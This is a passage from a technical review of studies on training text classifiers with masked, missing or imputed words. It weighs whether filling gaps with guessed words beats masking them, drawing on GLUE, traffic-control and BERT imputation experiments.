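Liu and Ma also trained the models on different fractions of the GLUE data at several missing ratios. Scores rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, at lower scores when more words were missing. They conclude that additional data cannot fully restore the lost performance.

The Poisson argument, by contrast, predicts full recovery given enough data. It also implies that training on an unmasked tenth of GLUE should work no better than training on all of GLUE with 90% of its words masked, which scored 0.165. That is hard to believe, because a tenth of MNLI is still 39,000 complete examples, more than ten times as many as in all of MRPC.

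Besides the mismatch between masked training sentences and intact test sentences, contradictory labels may help explain why the ceilings differ. If masking removes "not" from half of the negated sentences in an entailment task, the model is trained on near-identical texts with opposite labels. With more data of the same kind, the model will learn the correct label probabilities for these masked texts, but those probabilities are wrong for intact sentences, where the "not" is visible. The fixed training settings may also contribute.

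Because GLUE has a fixed size, the experiment could only increase the training data from a small fraction of the benchmark to all of it. The claim that even larger datasets would not close the gap is therefore extrapolated from curves that have flattened.

Liu and Ma also state that the amount of data needed to reach a given score grows exponentially with the missing ratio p. They illustrate this with the traffic experiment, not GLUE, and the claim does not follow from their formula, in which the data requirement grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). An exponential that matches the formula's doubling at p = 0.5 would give only a 3.5-fold increase at p = 0.9, where the formula gives a tenfold increase. At p = 1.0, where every word is missing, the exponential would give a fourfold increase, although no amount of blank text could train a classifier. The need for data probably grows slowly at first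 and then without limit, and some of the lost performance may not be recoverable.

### When masking improves a classifier

Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, fine-tuned three models on texts that mix two languages within a sentence. During fine-tuning, each input token had probability p of being replaced with a mask. The models were mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, two small language models that generate text from left to right.

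The models performed three tasks. In language identification, they labelled every word of a Spanish–English text as English, Spanish or other. In the transfer test, models trained on Spanish–English did the same for Nepali–English, which they had not seen in fine-tuning. In sentiment analysis, they labelled whole Spanish–English utterances as positive, negative or neutral. The scores are F1, averaged over the labels and weighted by how common each one is, and are multiplied by 100 here.

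| Task | Model | No masking | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | mBERT | 96.92 | 97.06 | 96.99 | 96.52 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 93.56 | 93.93 | 93.94 | 93.49 |
| | TinyLlama | 94.97 | 95.17 | 95.02 | 94.53 |
| Transfer to Nepali–English | mBERT | 73.85 | 75.85 | 73.25 | 67.72 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 81.86 | 81.88 | 82.32 | 82.33 |
| | TinyLlama | 80.24 | 82.39 | 83.20 | 82.56 |
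| Sentiment | mBERT | 51.04 | 52.73 | 51.79 | 53.25 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 49.18 | 53.99 | 51.22 | 45.65 |
| | TinyLlama | 51.97 | 53.17 | 50.33 | 43.13 |

At a masking rate of 10%, all nine scores are higher than without masking, so the benefit is unlikely to come only from picking the best of several rates after the fact. The gains in language identification are tiny, at 0.1 to 0.4 points. The sentiment scores are low and fluctuate between neighbouring rates, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much they vary from run to run. The largest single gain, 4.8 points for Qwen2.5 on sentiment, is therefore less reliable than the general direction of the results. At 50%, five of the nine scores are clearly lower than without masking, and Qwen2.5's language-identification score is marginally lower.

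Masking did not help every task. Scores on part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, fell steadily as masking increased. The researchers attribute this to the number of labels, which is 17. A simpler explanation may be that the model has to label the masked words too. A masked word's part of speech is harder to guess than its language, because neighbouring words are usually in the same language but usually belong to different classes.

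Xu and colleagues explain the gains as a kind of averaging. A sentence of T tokens has 2^T possible patterns of masks. If c is one such pattern and P(c) its probability, the average training step follows the gradient

Σ P(c) ∇L(c)

where L(c) is the model's error on the sentence with that pattern of masks, and the gradient ∇L(c) gives the change in the weights that affects this error most. The model thus learns to do well on average over many partial versions of each sentence, and it cannot rely on any single word. At a rate of 10%, a ten-token sentence arrives fully intact 35% of the time, so the model still gets plenty of practice on normal text. At 50%, it arrives intact about once in a thousand times.

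In Liu and Ma's experiment, by contrast, masking 10% of the words lowered the score by 0.008. This drop is more than five times the standard error at that level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both results can be true because the two experiments probably masked words differently. Xu and colleagues draw new masks every time the model processes a sentence. A word hidden in the first epoch is usually visible in the second, and over three epochs only one word in a thousand stays hidden throughout. Their models therefore lose almost no information and get a more varied training set. Liu and Ma do not say whether their masks changed between epochs, but they compare them to illegible words in a digitised text, which stay illegible. Permanent masks at the same rate would hide one word in ten throughout training.

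The studies also use different tasks and models, and neither compares permanent with changing masks on the same data, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the benefits of deliberate masking don't imply that scanner errors are harmless. A developer with damaged training data might still benefit from adding some changing masks to the permanent ones.

### Scarce data and damaged instructions

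Recent work on pretraining supports the idea that noise that keeps changing helps mainly by preventing memorisation. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the next word on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what a model of its size would normally get. They repeated the same text up to a hundred times or more. Without noise, the model's performance on new text peaked after 16 epochs and then got steadily worse, because the model was memorising the training text. They then corrupted some of the input tokens afresh at each step, while the model still had to predict the original ones.

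| Noise in the input | Best perplexity on new text | Epoch of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 16 |
| 15% masked | 49.9 | 28 |
| 30% masked | 50.6 | 40 |
| 5% replaced at random | 50.0 | 20 |
| 15% replaced at random | 46.6 | 28 |

(Chen and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which is converted here to perplexity.) All the noise helped, and it let the model keep learning from the same text for longer. Random words worked better than masks at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that random words make the task harder in a useful way, since the model has to judge from the context whether each word is genuine. The advantage of random words is consistent with the theoretical result that a text with random words can never be more informative than the same text with masks, because that result concerns how much a reader can learn from a damaged text. In these experiments,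 the original words are all available as targets, and the noise only has to keep the model from memorising them.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) provides a stricter test, because its baseline models were already strongly protected against memorising. Masking part of the input still improved their predictions at every model size, and larger models tended to gain more. The gains were small, and on a dataset of mostly computer code, perplexity fell by about 1 to 2%.

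Damage to fine-tuning data can also appear harmless because the test does not depend much on the fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) studied instruction-tuning, which trains a large language model on pairs of instructions and good answers so that it learns to do what users ask. They made versions of a set of about 123,000 pairs with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged. They used six kinds of damage in equal shares: deleting a quarter of the words at random, replacing a quarter with BERT's guesses, removing function words such as "the", shuffling words, inserting extra words and adding spelling mistakes. They left the answers intact, along with any text that the instructions referred to.

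They then tested the models on intact questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, the smaller of their two Llama models:

| Faulty instructions | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction-tuning | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| 0% | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| 25% | 65.9 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
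| 50% | 65.9 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
| 75% | 65.7 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| 100% | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

Damaging every instruction did no visible harm. The BIG-Bench Hard score rose by three points, but it also rose by three points when 25% of instructions were damaged and fell back at 50%, so the gain looks more like noise than a benefit. Alajrami and colleagues take the results as a sign that a model need not fully understand its instructions to learn from them.

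The first row suggests that the damage had little effect because instruction-tuning had added little to the model's score. The model scored almost as well without it, and at most two points on GSM8K depended on the fine-tuning data. In Liu and Ma's experiment, by contrast, the new classification head starts untrained and has to learn the labels from the damaged examples. With a quarter of the words masked, the classifier lost 7% of its above-chance score.

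## Experiments with artificial imputation of adjustable error

A developer whose training texts have gaps can leave the gaps masked or have a program guess the missing words. Guessing restores some of the lost words but adds a false word wherever the program is wrong. Liu and Ma wanted to find out how accurate the guesses have to be before filling the gaps is better than leaving them masked.

Real imputation methods are poorly suited to this question. As Liu and Ma point out, the effectiveness of these methods is hard to evaluate, and a researcher cannot set their accuracy by hand. Accuracy also falls as more words go missing, because a language model has far less context to guess from when nine words in ten are missing than when one in twenty is. Raising the missing ratio p would therefore also raise the error rate q, and it would be unclear which of the two had changed the score.

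The experiments used an artificial imputer that has access to the original word. It inserts a random word with a chosen probability q and otherwise restores the original.

### Losing and refilling the words of one sentence

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each word of a training sentence goes missing with probability p.
2. The imputer fills every gap. It knows where the gaps are, so this is exact imputation.
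3. Each filling is a random word from the vocabulary with probability q, and otherwise the original word.
4. A classifier trains on the filled text, with the original labels and the same settings as in the masking experiment.
5. Its average score on the eight GLUE tasks, S̃(p,q), is set against S(p), the score of a classifier trained on the same share of masked words.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.68, the film review from the earlier examples might go through these stages:

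| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study. |
| After the loss | It proves quite MASK as MASK intense, MASK character study. |
| After the filling | It proves quite gallon as an intense, Thursday character study. |

One classifier is trained on the second row and another on the third, both with the label "positive". In this example, the imputer restored "an" but got the other two words wrong.

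In the published code, a single function, perturb_sentence, both removes words and fills the gaps. The written description is slightly ambiguous, because the "accurate words" that the method replaces at random could include words that were never missing. The results fit only the narrower reading, in which the noise affects filled positions alone. If the imputer also corrupted intact words, even a small q would make it worse than masking at low p, where most words are intact. On GLUE, however, the imputer can get about two thirds of its fillings wrong at low p and still match masking.

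A restored word is identical to a word that was never lost. The filled text is therefore simply the original text with a share p × q of its words replaced at random. Filling 80% of the words with a quarter of the fillings wrong gives the same kind of text as filling 20% with all of them wrong, since both contain 20% random words. If N(r) is the score after training on text in which a share r of the words is random, then

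S̃(p,q) = N(pq)

Liu and Ma define the imputation advantage as the difference that filling makes:

A(p,q) = S̃(p,q) − S(p)

With the first equation, this becomes N(pq) − S(p), so the grid of results depends on only two curves, one for random words and one for masks. Liu and Ma don't make this simplification, but it makes their results easier to interpret.

### The heatmap and its break-even line

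A heatmap shows A(p,q), with the missing ratio p on the horizontal axis and the noise level q on the vertical axis. Red marks combinations where filling the gaps improved the score, and blue marks those where filling them lowered it.

The strongest red is in the lower right corner, where many words are missing and most fillings are correct. The blue lies along the top edge, near q = 1, where nearly every filling is a random word. The losses there are largest at a missing ratio of about 0.6.

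The line A(p,q) = 0 separates the two areas, and filling is better than masking below it. The line stays near q = 0.68 for missing ratios up to 0.4, then rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve with its midpoint near p = 0.7.

The flat line makes sense when few words are damaged, because each mask should then lower the score by a roughly constant amount c, and each random word by a roughly constant amount d. If a share p of n words is missing, masking them lowers the score by c × n × p. Filling them in lowers it by d × n × p × q, where q is the share of filled words that are random. The two losses are equal when q = c/d, which does not depend on p.

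At the other end, where every word is missing, the masked text contains nothing to learn from. An imputer that gets nine words in ten wrong still provides some evidence about which words go with which label. The line should therefore approach q = 1 as p approaches 1.

### What a wrong word costs

At p = 0.3 and q = 0.68, a point on the break-even line, masking removes 30 of every 100 words in the training text. Filling the masks restores about 10 of those words and puts random words in place of the other 20 or so. Classifiers trained on the masked and filled versions perform equally well, so about 20 random words do as much damage as 30 masks.

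If the effects add up linearly, one random word lowers the score about 1.5 times (1/0.68) as much as one mask. I calculated this ratio from the reported line; Liu and Ma do not give it. Linearity is a reasonable assumption at this level of damage because they describe the decline in the masking scores as nearly linear up to p = 0.4.

In information theory, the ratio for an ideal decoder is about 1.2. Replacing 20% of the words at random reduces a channel's capacity as much as masking 25% of them, but it harms these classifiers as much as masking 30% would. The two calculations measure different things, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if a real classifier is worse than an ideal decoder at spotting words that don't belong.

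The ratio of 1.5 is also imprecise. At p = 0.1, even perfect filling adds only 0.008 to the score, and each score has a standard error of about 0.0015, so the break-even point is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction. The scores are further apart at p = 0.3, where Liu and Ma report a standard error of 0.0043 for a difference between two scores in a related experiment. If the same error applies here, the break-even point lies between about 0.60 and 0.76, and the ratio between about 1.3 and 1.7. The fitted line should be more reliable than any single point because it uses many missing ratios.

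The ratio falls when more words are missing. If the logistic curve climbs from 0.68 to 1, it passes through 0.84 at its midpoint. At that error rate, an imputer filling in 70 missing words out of 100 would restore 11 and get 59 wrong. Those 59 random words would do as much damage as 70 masks, a ratio of only 1.2.

Two features of the experiment may also have affected the ratio:

- **The placeholder.** Masked training text contains a symbol that never occurs in the intact test sentences, and filled text does not. This should help the imputer, even when it is wrong. Random words still did more harm than masks, so their disadvantage would probably be larger without this effect. The size of the effect may also depend on which placeholder token the masked text used.
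- **The labels.** A CoLA sentence keeps the label "grammatical" even with "gallon" in the middle, so a classifier can learn that nonsense is acceptable English. Some of the extra cost of random words may come from this task, and the cost on film reviews alone could be lower.

### Large gains that a real imputer may not reach

The masking scores and the break-even line are enough to estimate much of the heatmap. A perfect imputer returns the intact text, so its gain is the clean score minus the masked score. For an imputer that is sometimes wrong, the estimate below treats a share r of random words as equivalent to a share r/0.68 of masks, based on the flat part of the break-even line.

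| Missing ratio p | Score with masks | Gain if all fillings are right | Gain if a quarter are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.428 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 0.7 | 0.319 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.302 | 0.265 |

The gains from imputation are small until about half of the words are missing, because masked text is good training material up to that point. They then grow quickly. With 90% of words missing (p = 0.9), an imputer that gets a quarter of the missing words wrong would still achieve nearly nine tenths of the gain from a perfect imputer.

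No real imputation method could do this from the text alone, because with nine words in ten missing, a film review such as "It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study" might be reduced to "as". The artificial imputer succeeds because it has access to the original text. Liu and Ma acknowledge that the accuracy of ordinary imputation methods changes with the missing ratio, so that such a method traces a curve across the heatmap rather than a horizontal line. That curve presumably rises to the right, away from the corner with the largest gains.

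The losses along the top edge are much smaller than the gains in the corner. At q = 1 the imputer restores nothing, so A(p,1) compares random words with masks at the same rate. The difference must be zero at p = 0, where there are no gaps to fill, and nearly zero at p = 1, where both texts are useless. The greatest harm must therefore lie in between, which is consistent with the reported position near 0.6. If the break-even line rises to q = 1, the loss there is roughly 0.05, about a tenth of the clean score.

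A developer therefore risks fairly little by filling in missing words rather than masking them, provided that the wrong guesses are random. Getting about a third of the words right is enough when the missing ratio is at most 0.4.

### Masks and random words on GLUE and at a road junction

The top edge of the heatmap is the paper's best evidence on whether wrong words harm a text classifier more than missing ones. According to the break-even line, training on text with 20% random words should leave 92% of the above-chance score from clean text, compared with 95% for 20% masks. At 27%, the figures are 88% for random words and 93% for masks. Random words do more harm, as theory predicts, but the difference is modest.

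Liu and Ma make the much stronger claim that noise is "significantly more detrimental" than missing data and makes training unstable. Their evidence comes largely from their other experiment, in which a program learns to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction.

The program receives 965 numbers, nearly all of which record whether a short stretch of lane is occupied. Every six seconds it chooses which traffic gets a green light, and it earns a higher reward when fewer cars are queuing. For comparison, the researchers ran an optimised signal with fixed timings.

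They damaged the program's input in three ways. One hid the far end of each lane. Another simulated missing data by leaving each car undetected with probability p, and the program still did better than the fixed signal until about 80% of the cars were invisible. The third added noise by giving each stretch of road a random reading, occupied or empty, with probability p. With this noise, the program fell behind the fixed signal once p passed 10%, and its scores fluctuated from one noise level to the next.

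Taken at face value, noise is eight times as harmful as missing data in this task, compared with 1.5 times on GLUE. But a noise level of 10% and a missing ratio of 10% are very different amounts of damage. Suppose that 100 cars are on the road, that each fills one stretch, and that there are 960 stretches in all:

| Damage | Cars that vanish | Cars that don't exist | Wrong readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
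| 10% of cars missing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% of cars missing | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% noise | 5 | 43 | 48 |

A random reading is correct half of the time, so 96 random readings produce about 48 errors. In this example, 48 errors from noise do as much harm as 80 from missing cars. Each error from noise is therefore less than twice as harmful as one from a missing car, which is close to the GLUE result. With fewer cars on the road, the ratio would be smaller. Because the number of cars is assumed, this calculation shows only that much of the eightfold difference may come from the choice of units.

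Another problem with the comparison is that the noise condition also added noise to the rewards, which the program learns from. The closest equivalent in text classification would be to mislabel some of the reviews. The GLUE labels stayed correct, so the traffic result combines the effects of noisy inputs and noisy rewards, while the GLUE result reflects only noisy inputs.

The program's decisions also affect its later inputs, since a badly timed green light leaves a longer queue. Liu and Ma suggest that errors compound in this way, which is plausible. A classifier that labels one sentence at a time does not have this problem. This difference is a reason to expect noise to do more harm in traffic control than in sentence classification, and a reason not to apply the traffic result to text.

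### Two labels and two kinds of imputer

Liu and Ma divide tasks into two types by the position of the break-even line on the heatmap. They call a task "noise-insensitive" if the line lies above the diagonal, where q = p, and "noise-sensitive" if it lies below. Their example of the first type is GLUE, and their example of the second is traffic control. They describe the sharp decline as typical of deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which the traffic program learns.

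Each label is based on a single setup, and the two setups differ in almost every respect. BERT was pretrained on billions of words, while the traffic program was a small network trained from scratch. The most important difference is that gaps were marked in the GLUE data but not in the junction data, so the junction imputer had to do general imputation, which can corrupt correct readings.

This difference alone could explain the labels. The traffic line starts at the origin of the heatmap, where p and q are both zero, as one would expect from an imputer that can corrupt any reading. When no cars are missing, such an imputer has nothing to repair, so any noise makes it harmful.

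Suppose the GLUE imputer worked in the same way, restoring all the missing words and then replacing each word of the text, lost or not, with a random one with probability q. A share q of the filled text would then be random words, so the break-even point would be where N(q) = S(p). Since 20% random words do as much harm as 30% masks, the break-even point at p = 0.3 would drop from q = 0.68 to q = 0.20. This is below the diagonal, so GLUE would count as "noise-sensitive" even though the task and model were unchanged.

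The same holds for any task in which random values do even slightly more harm than missing ones. With this kind of imputer, the line is always below the diagonal, and the label doesn't show how much more harm random values do.

The diagonal is also an odd dividing line for marked gaps. It compares the share of words that are missing with the share of fillings that are wrong, and there is no reason these should be equal at the point where a task becomes sensitive to noise. A task with a flat break-even line at q = 0.3 would be above the diagonal when 10% of the words are missing and below it when 50% are. The height of the flat part is a more useful measure because it shows how much a random word harms performance relative to a mask.

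In their first preprint, Liu and Ma named general imputation as the main reason for the traffic task's sensitivity. In the journal version, they give more weight to sequential decisions and mention general imputation as an additional cause. One could separate these causes by telling the traffic imputer which cars are missing, or by hiding the positions of the gaps from the GLUE imputer. The paper reports neither experiment.

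They tried one realistic imputer at the junction, which marks an empty stretch of road as occupied if enough cars are around it. At p = 0.6, the imputer lowered the reward by 22 points, with a standard error of 15. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, so the journal version reports "no clear advantage", whereas the first preprint reported more harm than benefit.

### Errors that follow a pattern

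Liu and Ma acknowledge that their corruption methods are simple, that real corruption can be correlated or structured, and that random noise may not capture how practical imputers behave. They leave open whether the findings apply to other fields. The simplicity of the methods matters a great deal for the break-even line, because the artificial imputer makes errors that are unusually easy for a model to learn to compensate for.

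The errors in artificial imputation are independent of each other, of the surrounding words and of the label, and they are spread over the whole vocabulary. If the 67,000 training examples of SST-2 average ten words each, then at p = 0.3 and q = 0.68 the filled text contains about 137,000 random words. Divided evenly among 30,000 vocabulary entries, each word appears in error between four and five times. Four or five misplaced copies of "good", split between favourable and unfavourable reviews, will hardly affect what a classifier learns about the word from its genuine appearances. The errors are likely to have much effect only on what it learns about rare words, which may have just a few genuine appearances.

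A real imputer tends to choose some words more than others. If it usually fills a missing adjective with "good", then 1,000 unfavourable reviews that have each lost an adjective could all gain the word "good". These errors would all make the reviews look more positive, so more training data would not average them out. At the same error rate, such an imputer might do much more harm than the artificial one.

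Evidence from outside text classification suggests that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, built a tool that searches for the structured errors that most damage a machine-learning system. Corrupting around 5% of the data with these errors severely reduced performance, far more than random or hand-designed errors did. The tool is designed to find the worst case, whereas a gap-filler's errors aren't selected to do harm. Still, the result means that an error rate alone, such as q = 0.68, cannot guarantee that filling the gaps is safe.

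The artificial imputer's correct fillings are unrealistic too, because it restores "compelling" as often as "an". A real language model is much more likely to restore "an", which the grammar of the sentence almost determines, than "compelling", which dozens of adjectives could replace. Two imputers could therefore both get a third of the words right, with one restoring many of the words that decide the label and the other restoring mostly articles and prepositions. The real imputer's errors can also do less damage, since "gripping" in place of "compelling" is an error by the definition of q but leaves the review as favourable as it was.

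## Experiments that fill the gaps with real language models

Liu and Ma also filled the gaps in the GLUE training data with two real imputation methods, neither of which had access to the original words. The method using word vectors lowered the scores, while the one using BERT's guesses raised them.

### Word vectors and BERT on the GLUE tasks

The word-vector method uses GloVe, a published collection that gives each English word one fixed vector. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. To fill a gap, the method looks for a word whose vector points in a similar direction to those of the surrounding words. Liu and Ma found that classifiers trained on the filled-in text did clearly worse than those trained on text with the gaps left masked.

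A likely reason is that a word similar to its neighbours is rarely the right word to put between them. In "an intense, MASK character study", the best match might be "intensity", which doesn't fit the grammar. The method performs like an imputer above the break-even line in the artificial test.

BERT is better suited to filling gaps because its pretraining included that task. At p = 0.3, text filled by BERT gave a score 0.046 higher than masked text, with a standard error of 0.0043. To save computing time, Liu and Ma ran this experiment on a tenth of the data.

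That gain can't be judged against the scores on the full data, where even a perfect imputer would gain only 0.039 at this missing ratio. The proper baseline is the score of classifiers trained on the same tenth of the data with the gaps masked, which Liu and Ma show only in a graph. Masking must have lowered the score by more than 0.039 on this smaller dataset, unless BERT's guesses were better training material than the original words. A larger drop is plausible because a tenth of RTE is only 250 examples, which contain few repeats of any pattern and give the network few training steps to get used to the placeholder. The experiment is good evidence that BERT's fillings help when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show how much they would help on all of GLUE.

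BERT's guesses probably help because they replace the placeholders, which makes the filled sentences more like the intact ones in the test. The guesses add little that the classifier could not have inferred itself. Unlike the artificial imputer, BERT derives them from the masked text alone, and the classifier is also built on BERT, so it starts with the same knowledge of English.

If so, filling should help less when the test sentences have gaps as well. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, made a comparison of this kind on SST-2, as a control in a study of methods for explaining classifiers. They chose words at random in both the training and the test sentences, and either deleted them or replaced them with BERT's guesses. These are the average accuracies of five classifiers at each level:

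| Words damaged | Deleted | Filled by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| 30% | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Filling never changed the accuracy by more than half a point. This experiment covers only one task and compares filling with deletion rather than with masking, so it does not contradict Liu and Ma's result. But we would expect such a small effect if BERT's guesses make the training text look more normal without recovering much of what was lost.

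Pham and colleagues also ranked words by how much a trained classifier's confidence changed when they deleted each one. Deleting the top 10% of words lowered accuracy by about 18 points, to 74.6%. Replacing those words with BERT's guesses instead gave 76.8%, a recovery of about 2 points. For the top 30% of words, using BERT's guesses made no difference.

### How often a model finds the missing word

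A researcher can measure an imputer's accuracy by hiding words and counting how often it restores exactly the same ones. Three studies did this under different conditions:

- Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and took BERT's top guess. They used film reviews, the entailment pairs of a dataset called e-SNLI, and MultiRC, a reading test with passages of about 300 tokens.
- Talman and colleagues hid the first noun or the first verb of each sentence in MRPC's development set and let RoBERTa guess it. They then repeated the test after deleting all the other nouns or verbs.
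- Shah, Zheng and Barber (2018), in *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas*, dropped 30% of the words from sentences in unpublished books. Their network, AUTR, is older in design than BERT. It starts from random guesses and improves them over several rounds.

| Model | Text | Missing words | Restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | One | 49% |
| BERT | Entailment pairs | One | 59% |
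| BERT | Long passages | One | 65% |
| RoBERTa | News sentences | First noun | 34.1% |
| RoBERTa | News sentences | First noun, with the other nouns deleted | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa | News sentences | First verb | 66.4% |
| RoBERTa | News sentences | First verb, with the other verbs deleted | 31.1% |
| AUTR | Books | 30% of all words | 34.1% |

The RoBERTa rows are the best evidence that a real imputer gets worse as damage increases, because the model and the hidden words stay the same and only the context changes. From the first test to the second, the error rate rose from 66% to 85% for nouns and from 34% to 69% for verbs. Nouns can make up over 40% of a sentence in MRPC, so the second test removed a lot of context. It also did not mark where the other words had been, which probably made guessing harder than it would be in masked text.

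This fits the expectation that a real imputer moves away from the most favourable corner of Liu and Ma's heatmap as more words go missing. A newer language model would predict more words correctly than BERT or RoBERTa, but no model can determine from the rest of the sentence alone whether a reviewer wrote "compelling" or "gripping". A large model might still restore the right word if its training data included the review, but its accuracy on public benchmarks would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on newly scanned documents.

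The type of word also makes a large difference. RoBERTa recovered missing verbs about twice as often as missing nouns, perhaps because the first verb of a news sentence is often "said" or "was", while the first noun is often a name.

### Why the share of wrong guesses is not q

AUTR filled in the wrong word 66% of the time, and RoBERTa had the same error rate on nouns in otherwise intact sentences. This error rate differs from q, the share of fillings that are random words, because a language model's wrong guesses are not random. If the two were the same, both models would be almost exactly at the break-even point of q = 0.68, and filling the gaps would hardly help.

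One way to compare the two is to ask how many random words would do the same damage as the imputer's actual errors. Let e be the share of gaps that the imputer fills with something other than the original word. Let h be the average harm of such an error, on a scale where a random word does a harm of 1. Then

equivalent q ≈ e × h

and filling the gaps beats masking them while e × h is below 0.68, at least when fewer than about 40% of the words are missing. If most wrong guesses are near-synonyms and h is 0.5, the imputer could miss the original word every time and still do better than masking. If many wrong guesses have the opposite meaning and h is 1.5, it must restore at least 55% of the words.

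This calculation gives every restored word equal weight, which favours an imputer that restores mostly predictable words. Pham and colleagues compared BERT's accuracy on all words with its accuracy on words that human annotators had marked as important for the label. BERT's accuracy was 49% on all words and 41% on the marked words in film reviews, and 59% and 43% in entailment pairs. In the long passages, accuracy was higher on the marked words (69%) than on all words (65%), but there the annotators had marked whole sentences rather than single words.

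**Effect of one filled word on accuracy.** Pham and colleagues also changed a single word in intact test sentences and measured how much accuracy fell. Before the change, their classifiers were 87.8% accurate on film reviews, 90.9% on entailment pairs and 69.1% on long passages.

| Text | Points lost when one word is deleted | Points lost when BERT replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.5 | 2.2 |
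| Entailment pairs | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Long passages | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The classifiers' decisions nearly always stayed the same after the replacement. In many cases, though, BERT guessed the original word, so the sentence had not changed, and these cases cannot show whether wrong guesses are harmless. For example, one review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 98%.

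Pham and colleagues criticise input marginalisation for this reason. This method of explaining classifiers measures a word's importance by how much the classifier's output changes when BERT's suggestions replace the word. Words like "stepping" are always rated unimportant because BERT usually suggests the same word. This was true even after the researchers randomised the weights in the classifier's last layer.

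If each replacement was BERT's top guess, the accuracy figures give a rough estimate of the harm done by wrong guesses. On entailment pairs, 41% of the guesses differed from the original word. Only these could have caused the 4.9-point loss, so accuracy on the sentences that changed would have fallen by about 12 points. The same calculation gives a drop of about 4 points for film reviews. Wrong guesses fall on words that are hard to predict, so deleting those words would probably also reduce accuracy more than the average deletion.

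It makes sense that performance drops more on entailment, because a plausible wrong word can change the correct answer. One hypothesis in e-SNLI is "John Deere equipment is being worked on by two farmers". If an imputer replaced "farmers" with "mechanics", the sentence would read just as well, but it would no longer follow from a premise about farmers. Part of the drop may therefore come from labels that are no longer correct. Changing one word of a film review rarely makes its label wrong, unless the whole judgement depends on that word.

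None of these studies measured h directly, which would require replacing BERT's wrong guesses with random words and comparing the two scores. Their results suggest that h varies with the task, even for the same imputer, and is higher for entailment than for sentiment.

### Correcting misspelt words in unknown positions

All of these imputers know where the gaps are. In *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, Sun and Jiang (2019) made an early attempt to use BERT when the damaged positions are unknown. Their method checks every word of a sentence from left to right, except numbers and punctuation:

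1. It replaces the word with one, two, three or four mask tokens, since the correct word may consist of several tokens.
2. It adds a copy of the noisy sentence after the masked one, so that BERT also has the misspelt word as a clue.
3. BERT proposes about 3,000 candidates that might fit the context.
4. The method picks the candidate closest in spelling to the word in the text, counting how many letters it would have to change, add or remove.

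A correct word stays unchanged if it is among the candidates, because its distance from itself is zero. This protects most correct words, which general imputation might otherwise corrupt. If a correct word is not among the candidates, the most similar candidate replaces it.

The 3,000 candidates are about a tenth of BERT's vocabulary, so the context rules out most words, but the method still needs the spelling to choose among the rest. It would therefore help little when a word is missing completely.

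Sun and Jiang damaged a fifth of the words in the test data. The artificial noise swapped, deleted, replaced or inserted letters inside a word, and the natural noise used real typing errors from the edit histories of texts. They compared their method with a commercial spell-checker on three tasks. The first was SNLI, the entailment dataset on which e-SNLI builds, with an older type of network as the classifier. The second was MRPC with RoBERTa. The third was English-to-German translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

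| Task and noise | Clean text | Noisy text | After the spell-checker | After denoising with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (accuracy), artificial | 84.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| SNLI (accuracy), natural | 84.0 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| MRPC (F1), artificial | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| MRPC (F1), natural | 84.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Translation (BLEU), artificial | 28.1 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
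| Translation (BLEU), natural | 28.1 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 21.4 |

Denoising with BERT improved every score, but it recovered a larger share of the loss from artificial noise than from natural noise. On SNLI, it recovered 6 of the 9 points lost to artificial noise and 3 of the 10 lost to natural noise. Testing only on artificial errors would therefore have overstated the method's benefit. The gains on MRPC are about one point, which could be chance on a test set of that size.

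The method also lowered scores on clean text, from 84.0 to 83.0 on SNLI and from 84.3 to 83.6 on MRPC. For MRPC, Sun and Jiang had already raised the number of candidates to about 10,000, because the news sentences contain many names that BERT would not have proposed.

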